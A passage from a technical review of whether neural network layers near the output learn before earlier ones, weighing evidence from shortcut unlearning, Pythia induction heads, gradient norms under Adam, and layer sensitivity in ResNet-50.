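where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. The fraction $\alpha_\ell$ is how much of the shortcut's signal the layer encodes, $\kappa_\ell$ measures the curvature of the loss, and the two $V$s are the layer's squared weight norms in each solution. Truong and Truong argue that the classification head, their name for the readout, has the largest $\alpha_\ell$ and so leaves the shortcut first.

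This proof depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the head has a larger share of the shortcut instead of deriving this from the training process, and a larger share shortens the time only if curvature and norm ratios don't differ too much between layers. The paper is also inconsistent about the norms. Its definition requires shortcut solutions to have larger weights, but its explanation of why training finds them first describes their weights as smaller, which would make the logarithm negative.

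In the experiment, the head's squared norm peaked before that of the first convolutional layer and fell further from its peak, by 45% compared with 31%. Truong and Truong interpret this as the head being the first to stop relying on the shortcut, but they didn't measure how much each layer relied on the borders. Their own results show that a falling norm is a poor measure of that reliance. In two versions of ResNet-18 with different normalization, the total norm fell by 67% and 66%, but accuracy on images without borders was 51% in one and 78% in the other.

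A second dataset doesn't clearly support the order either. On photographs of faces, the ratio of the output head's norm to the first layer's rose from 0.65 to 2.33 as weight decay increased. The paper presents this as confirmation, although the ratio should fall if stronger weight decay shrinks the head faster than the first layer.

Even if the theory is correct, it only describes how a network replaces one solution with another. The head could be the first layer to stop using the border shortcut without having been the first to learn it.

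### Previous-token heads in Pythia

Induction heads also form in language models trained on ordinary text, but there the order looks different. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) followed them through 22 public checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 410M. In both models, the previous-token score of the eventual main previous-token head jumped from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, and induction behavior followed within the same window. In the 410M model, the previous-token head is in layer 5 and the main induction heads Li examined are in layers 8 to 11, so the part nearer the input appeared first, or at nearly the same time.

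This is a counterexample to a simple rule that later layers become functional first, but it is weaker evidence against the order in which the small models learned their weights. An induction head can't show induction behavior until a previous-token head supplies the records it needs. Even if the induction heads' matching weights had been ready at step 512, they would have shown this behavior only once the layer-5 head worked.

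Li also measured how closely the induction heads' weights were aligned with what the previous-token head writes. This alignment rose in the same window, so there is no sign that the induction heads were ready well in advance. But Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so a lead of a few dozen steps in either direction would not be detectable. In the proof by Edelman and colleagues, the second layer leads by only one step.

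Ordinary text may also reverse the order, because it gives previous-token heads other uses. In Bietti and colleagues' task, the character before the current one helps only through the induction circuit. In English, the last two words together predict the next one better than the last word alone. A previous-token head can therefore add information to the residual stream that the readout can use without an induction head. An output-first order seems most likely where an early layer helps only through a later layer.

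In the first part of the sequence in *Birth of a Transformer*, the model learns to turn an attended token into a prediction before it learns where to attend. Li's measurements don't show when this happens. Gao and Gao's results for OLMo 2, in which the model learned to copy labels before it learned to retrieve the right one, fit this part better.

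## Does gradient size explain the order?

Gradient size is a poor general explanation for output-first order, though it may well affect the order in some networks, especially those trained with plain gradient descent. The error signal can shrink on its way from the output to the input, so late layers would get larger updates and learn sooner. But an optimizer can cancel these differences in size, and a large gradient doesn't necessarily help with the task. A limited search found no study that compares each layer's gradient norm with its probe onset.

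### How gradients shrink

A layer's gradient norm is the square root of the sum of its squared gradient entries. For a linear layer $h_\ell = W_\ell h_{\ell-1}$ and a single example, it is the product of two sizes:

$$\lVert \nabla_{W_\ell} \rVert = \lVert \delta_\ell \rVert \, \lVert h_{\ell-1} \rVert.$$

The error signal $\delta_\ell$ has passed through every layer above, so it contains a product of their Jacobians:

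$$\delta_\ell = J_{\ell+1}^\top J_{\ell+2}^\top \cdots J_L^\top \, \delta_L.$$

If each of ten layers halves the gradient signal as it travels backward, only $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, of it reaches the earliest layers. This is the vanishing-gradient problem. But if each layer makes the signal 1.5 times larger, it grows about 58-fold. If gradient size determined the order, the early layers would then learn first.

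Residual connections greatly reduce the shrinkage. When a layer adds its update to the residual stream, its Jacobian is $I + G_\ell$, where $G_\ell$ is the Jacobian of the update alone. The identity matrix $I$ passes the error signal down unchanged, even if the update contributes nothing. If each layer's update reduces the signal by 5%, about 60% is left after ten layers.

Normalization also helps, because it keeps the size of each layer's input, $\lVert h_{\ell-1} \rVert$, from shrinking or growing with depth. It doesn't make all gradients equal, though. If a normalization directly follows a weight matrix, doubling the weights leaves the normalized output unchanged but halves their gradient.

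Gradients are still often larger near the output. *Dead Weights, Live Signals* (2026) connects several frozen language models with small trained matrices. The matrices that feed the output node had consistently larger gradient norms than those further back, which the gradient reached only after passing through frozen models. In ordinary language models, the readout alone accounts for most of the total gradient norm, according to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026).

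The readout's share of the gradient may come partly from its number of weights. A matrix with 100 times as many weights as another has a gradient norm ten times as large if their typical gradient entries are the same size. The report also describes the readout as the least stable layer, and normalizing its weights improved a 1-billion-parameter model's benchmark scores throughout training. So a large gradient there doesn't necessarily mean the layer is learning fast.

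### Adam removes most differences in size

Most language models, including Pythia, train with Adam or a close variant. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. It then changes the weight by

$$-\eta \, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, often $10^{-8}$. If the gradient is steady at 0.01, then $m = 0.01$ and $\sqrt{v} = 0.01$, and the step is almost exactly $\eta$. If the gradient is steady at 0.00001, the step is $0.999\,\eta$. With plain gradient descent, the first weight would move 1,000 times as far as the second.

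Under Adam, the size of a weight's average step depends more on how steady its gradient is than on how large it is. If the gradient has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average step is roughly $\eta\mu/\sqrt{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$. Suppose a late layer's gradients have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while an early layer's have a mean and standard deviation of 0.00001. The late layer's gradients are typically thousands of times larger, but its average step is only $0.1\,\eta$, compared with $0.7\,\eta$ for the early layer.

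If late layers learn first in Pythia, their larger raw gradients are unlikely to be the main reason. Gradient size could matter more in image classifiers trained with SGD.

### Different gradients, equal growth

Even without Adam, a layer with a larger gradient doesn't always get ahead. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, study what happens when two networks are averaged one layer at a time. Their simplest example is a two-layer linear network with one weight per layer and the loss $(1 - aw)^2$, which is zero when the product of the weights is 1. Let $w$ be the hidden weight and $a$ the readout. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

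$$\dot a = 2(1 - aw)\,w, \qquad \dot w = 2(1 - aw)\,a.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $2a$ and the second by $2w$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}a^2 = 4(1 - aw)\,aw = \frac{d}{dt}w^2.$$

The difference $a^2 - w^2$ therefore stays constant during training. This is the one-weight version of the symmetry between features and readout in the model that Li, Agrawal and colleagues analyzed.

For example, suppose the readout starts at 0.1 and the hidden weight at 1:

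| | Readout $a$ | Hidden weight $w$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of gradient at the start | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Weight at the start | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Weight at the end | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| Growth of squared weight | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The readout's gradient is ten times as large at first, yet the two squared weights grow by the same amount at every moment, so neither layer learns first by that measure. If we measure learning by distance moved instead, the readout moves further and gets halfway sooner. As in the longer chain of single weights, this is because it is the smaller weight, not because it is nearer the output.

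The conservation law requires very small steps and no weight decay, and it doesn't hold under Adam. With steady gradients, Adam would move both weights roughly the same distance, about 0.55 each.

### A large gradient can be mostly noise

Researchers usually compute gradients on a batch of examples, which adds noise to the norm. If $g$ is the gradient over all the data, $T$ is the total variance of the gradients from single examples, and $B$ is the batch size, then the average squared norm is

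$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_B \rVert^2 = \lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{T}{B}.$$

Suppose a late layer has $\lVert g \rVert = 1$ and $T = 100{,}000$, and an early layer has $\lVert g \rVert = 2$ and $T = 10{,}000$. With batches of 1,000 examples, the typical gradient norm is about 10 in the late layer and about 3.7 in the early layer. The late layer seems to have the stronger gradient, but the consistent part of its gradient, $\lVert g \rVert$, is half as large as the early layer's.

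A consistent gradient may also have little to do with the classes a probe predicts. Early in training, much of the readout's gradient may go toward fitting how common each token is, which lowers the loss without helping the model distinguish praise from complaint. For a small weight change $u_\ell$ in layer $\ell$, the loss on a task changes by about $g_\ell^{\text{task}} \cdot u_\ell$, where $g_\ell^{\text{task}}$ is the gradient of the task's loss. If the two vectors are perpendicular, this product is zero whatever their lengths, so the weight change has almost no effect on the task.

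Some evidence suggests that much of the movement in a language model's weights doesn't add up to lasting change. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) compared how each Pythia weight moved over 1,000 steps with how it moved over the next 5,000. In Pythia-70M, weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices soon became slightly more likely to reverse direction than to keep it. The total distance a layer's weights move can therefore overstate the layer's progress. However, the comparison starts at step 7,000, by which time probes can already detect many linguistic properties.

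Large updates weren't generally the noisiest. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues sorted each matrix's weights into 16 groups by how much they had recently moved. In 27.2% of the groups that had moved most, more than 70% of the weights continued in the same direction, compared with 0.1% of the groups that had moved least. But this compares updates within a matrix, not gradients between layers.

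### Sensitivity in ResNet-50

In *Layers Matter*, Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026) measured a different property, which they call layer sensitivity. They define a layer's sensitivity $s_\ell$ as the largest eigenvalue of that layer's part of the Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most sharply when only that layer's weights change.

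Sensitivity and gradient norm are related but can rank layers differently. Near a minimum, moving a layer's weights a distance $d$ in its most sensitive direction raises the loss by $\frac{1}{2}s_\ell d^2$ and produces a gradient of size $s_\ell d$. A layer with sensitivity 100 at a distance of 0.01 has a gradient of 1, while a layer with sensitivity 1 at a distance of 5 has a gradient of 5. At the minimum, every gradient is zero regardless of sensitivity.

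Moser and colleagues also prove that average squared gradients can't recover sensitivity. Near the end of training, those averages approximate the diagonal of the Hessian, but layers with the same diagonal can have very different largest eigenvalues. With just two weights, the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

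have the same diagonal but largest eigenvalues of 1 and 2. With $d$ weights, the ratio can be as large as $d$.

In a randomly initialized ResNet-50, sensitivity rose steadily with depth, from about 301 in the first convolution to about 127,000 in the classification head. This could favor the output side under plain gradient descent. Near a minimum, a step is stable only if the learning rate is below $2/s_\ell$, which is about 0.000016 for the head and 0.0066 for the first convolution. A single learning rate low enough for the head would therefore be about 400 times below the first convolution's limit, and the first convolution would learn slowly.

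That argument probably applies only briefly, because sensitivity changes quickly. In two smaller networks trained from scratch, the ranking of layers by sensitivity kept changing for roughly the first 200 steps. In a trained ResNet-50, sensitivity was 39 in the first convolution and 3,167 in the first group of residual blocks, then fell with each later group, reaching 23.5 in the head.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the head's low value in the trained network. Moser and colleagues measured a 100-class head rather than the network's original 1,000-class ImageNet head. When they used ten classes at a time, the head was no longer the least sensitive part.

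The change was more limited in a version of ResNet-50 trained from random weights, where the most sensitive part moved only from the head to the last group of blocks, just below it. At the start, sensitivity was 32,600 in the head and 11,500 in the last group of blocks. After the first of ten image-classification tasks, it was 1.9 in the head and 21.2 in the last group.

The most sensitive layer also varies among vision transformers. A ViT-B/16 pretrained on standard ImageNet was most sensitive at its input embedding, but one pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k was most sensitive near the output, in the eleventh of its 12 blocks. Moser and colleagues didn't measure when any of these layers became readable, so their results suggest a possible cause of output-first order but don't show that it has this effect.

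### Small gradients could explain either order

Vanishing gradients also appear among the explanations for why early layers settle first. Adilova and colleagues review three:

- Early layers stay closer to their starting weights, while later layers move further away.
- The loss is smoother with respect to the early layers' weights, which lets them converge quickly.
- The early layers' gradients vanish as the loss falls.

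These explanations partly contradict each other. As Adilova and colleagues point out, it is unclear whether early layers stop changing because they have found good weights or because they no longer receive a useful signal. The ResNet-50 measurements don't show which explanation is right. At random initialization, the loss is smoothest with respect to the first convolution, but in the trained network, it curves most sharply with respect to the early residual blocks.

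The same small gradients could make early layers become useful late but appear to settle early, because their weights barely change. Raising the early layers' learning rate near the end of training could help tell the explanations apart. If the loss then fell, those layers had probably stopped too soon. The success of Freeze Training suggests that stopping early did little harm in the CIFAR-10 networks, but it doesn't show why those layers would have stopped on their own.

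### Comparing gradients with onsets

The closest thing to a direct test is *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), which examines which layers of a language model memorize individual examples in classification tasks, rather than when each layer learns. Each layer's gradient norm agreed fairly well with the results of swapping or retraining layers, but only weakly with probe results. In a control experiment where the correct layers were known, the gradients failed to identify them for one model. The paper recommends against relying on gradients alone. It doesn't test whether layers with larger gradients become readable sooner.

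Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), a blog post from an AI safety company, tracks gradients across Pythia's checkpoints. It shows histograms of the gradients for the feed-forward output weights of a 125-million-parameter model. The gradients' spread shrinks early in training, and the shape of their distribution changes at about step 20,000. The post gives no gradient norms for individual layers and uses no probes.

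Other measurements in the post give less direct evidence about the hypothesis. The feed-forward input matrix in Pythia's first layer moved much less from its starting values than the same matrix in other layers, as we would expect if early layers received weaker updates. But the input embedding, which is even further from the output, organized letters and digits into clear groups very early in training and then stayed stable. So distance from the output isn't enough on its own to make a part of the network learn late. The embedding may have learned early because the residual stream gives the error signal a direct path to it.

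Pythia's checkpoints store weights, not gradients, so a proper test would have to recompute the gradients. At each checkpoint, a researcher could rebuild the training batch, run backpropagation without updating the weights, and record the norm of each layer's gradient. To remove the noise from batch sampling, they could compute the gradient on two separate random batches and take the dot product, which averages to $\lVert g \rVert^2$, where $g$ is the gradient without that noise. Adam's updates also depend on its running averages, so gradients alone don't give the size of the updates. The change in weights between neighboring checkpoints, which Wang and colleagues used, is a simpler measure of net movement.

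The onsets might be too close together to compare precisely. For the word categories in Pythia-160M's readout, He and colleagues found every onset between steps 128 and 1,000, a period with only four public checkpoints. If the 12 hidden layers became readable over the same period, many would share an onset. He and colleagues also tried thresholds based on how well probes scored with shuffled labels and with random groups of similar words. Setting such a threshold for each layer would help correct for differences in their starting baselines.

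Even a strong correlation between gradient size and onset across layers would be hard to interpret. If gradient norms rise steadily toward the output while onsets get steadily earlier, their rank correlation is −1, whatever the cause. It would be better to compare the same layer across the ten PolyPythias runs of one model size and check whether it becomes readable sooner in runs where its gradient is unusually large. The result could still be misleading for late layers, because they receive information from earlier layers through the residual stream.

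### Changing the updates

Two experiments could test the cause directly. Multiplying a single layer's gradient by 100 just before it reaches Adam would raise the gradient norm but leave the layer's step almost unchanged. If the onset stays the same, the norm itself doesn't matter. Multiplying the layer's learning rate by four would make its steps larger without directly changing its gradient. If only this change makes the onset earlier, then the size of the update matters, and raw gradient norm is a poor substitute for it.

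Existing experiments with separate learning rates for different layers don't measure the order in which the layers learn. An experiment by He and colleagues varied only the readout's rate and didn't measure when the hidden layers learned. Moser and colleagues gave a pretrained vision transformer lower learning rates in layers closer to the input while it learned ten groups of classes in sequence. Average final accuracy over five runs rose from 91.35% to 91.80%, but there was no gain with a different pretraining method. These networks had already learned useful features, so the result doesn't show which layers learn first when training starts from random weights.

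Freezing a layer is a stronger intervention because it stops the layer's updates altogether. Billa tried freezing layers during the early collapse, but the results varied by seed, so the experiment would need many more runs to be informative.

Zhang, Do and colleagues (2021), in *Train your classifier first*, tested a training order that runs from the output to the input. Their method has four steps:

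1. Train the whole network in the usual way.
2. Freeze the layer nearest the output and reset all the others to random weights.
3. Retrain the reset layers.
4. Freeze one more layer from the top and repeat, stopping if the error on validation data rises.

They applied this to a speech-recognition network with four recurrent layers and an output layer. The share of wrong characters on test recordings fell with all three random seeds, from 9.7% to 8.2%, from 10.4% to 8.5% and from 10.2% to 8.9%. For one seed, they tried the reverse, freezing the lowest layer and retraining those above it, and the error rose from 9.7% to 10.5%. Extra training alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain, although one run is little evidence. In a recurrent language model, freezing the top layer and retraining the rest improved test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) only from 65.6 to about 65.2.

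Trained upper layers can thus help new lower layers reach a better solution. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to freezing the classifier, which stops it from overfitting. They didn't measure gradients, so the result doesn't show that gradient size matters. It also isn't evidence that the upper layers learn first in ordinary training, because they originally learned alongside lower layers that were also improving.

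Another of their experiments supports that explanation. They trained a network on 80% of the speech data and saved its top two layers at different epochs. They then froze each saved pair and trained new lower layers beneath it on the other 20%. The pair from about epoch 11 gave the lowest error, and later pairs gave higher error. The original network's validation loss was also lowest around that epoch.

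One could test the order of learning by starting with random weights in every layer, then training only the upper layers for the first few hundred steps and only the lower layers for the same number. A second run would reverse the order, and a third would train all the layers together. Probing every layer and repeating each run with several seeds would show whether giving the upper layers a head start makes the lower layers start learning to classify sooner.
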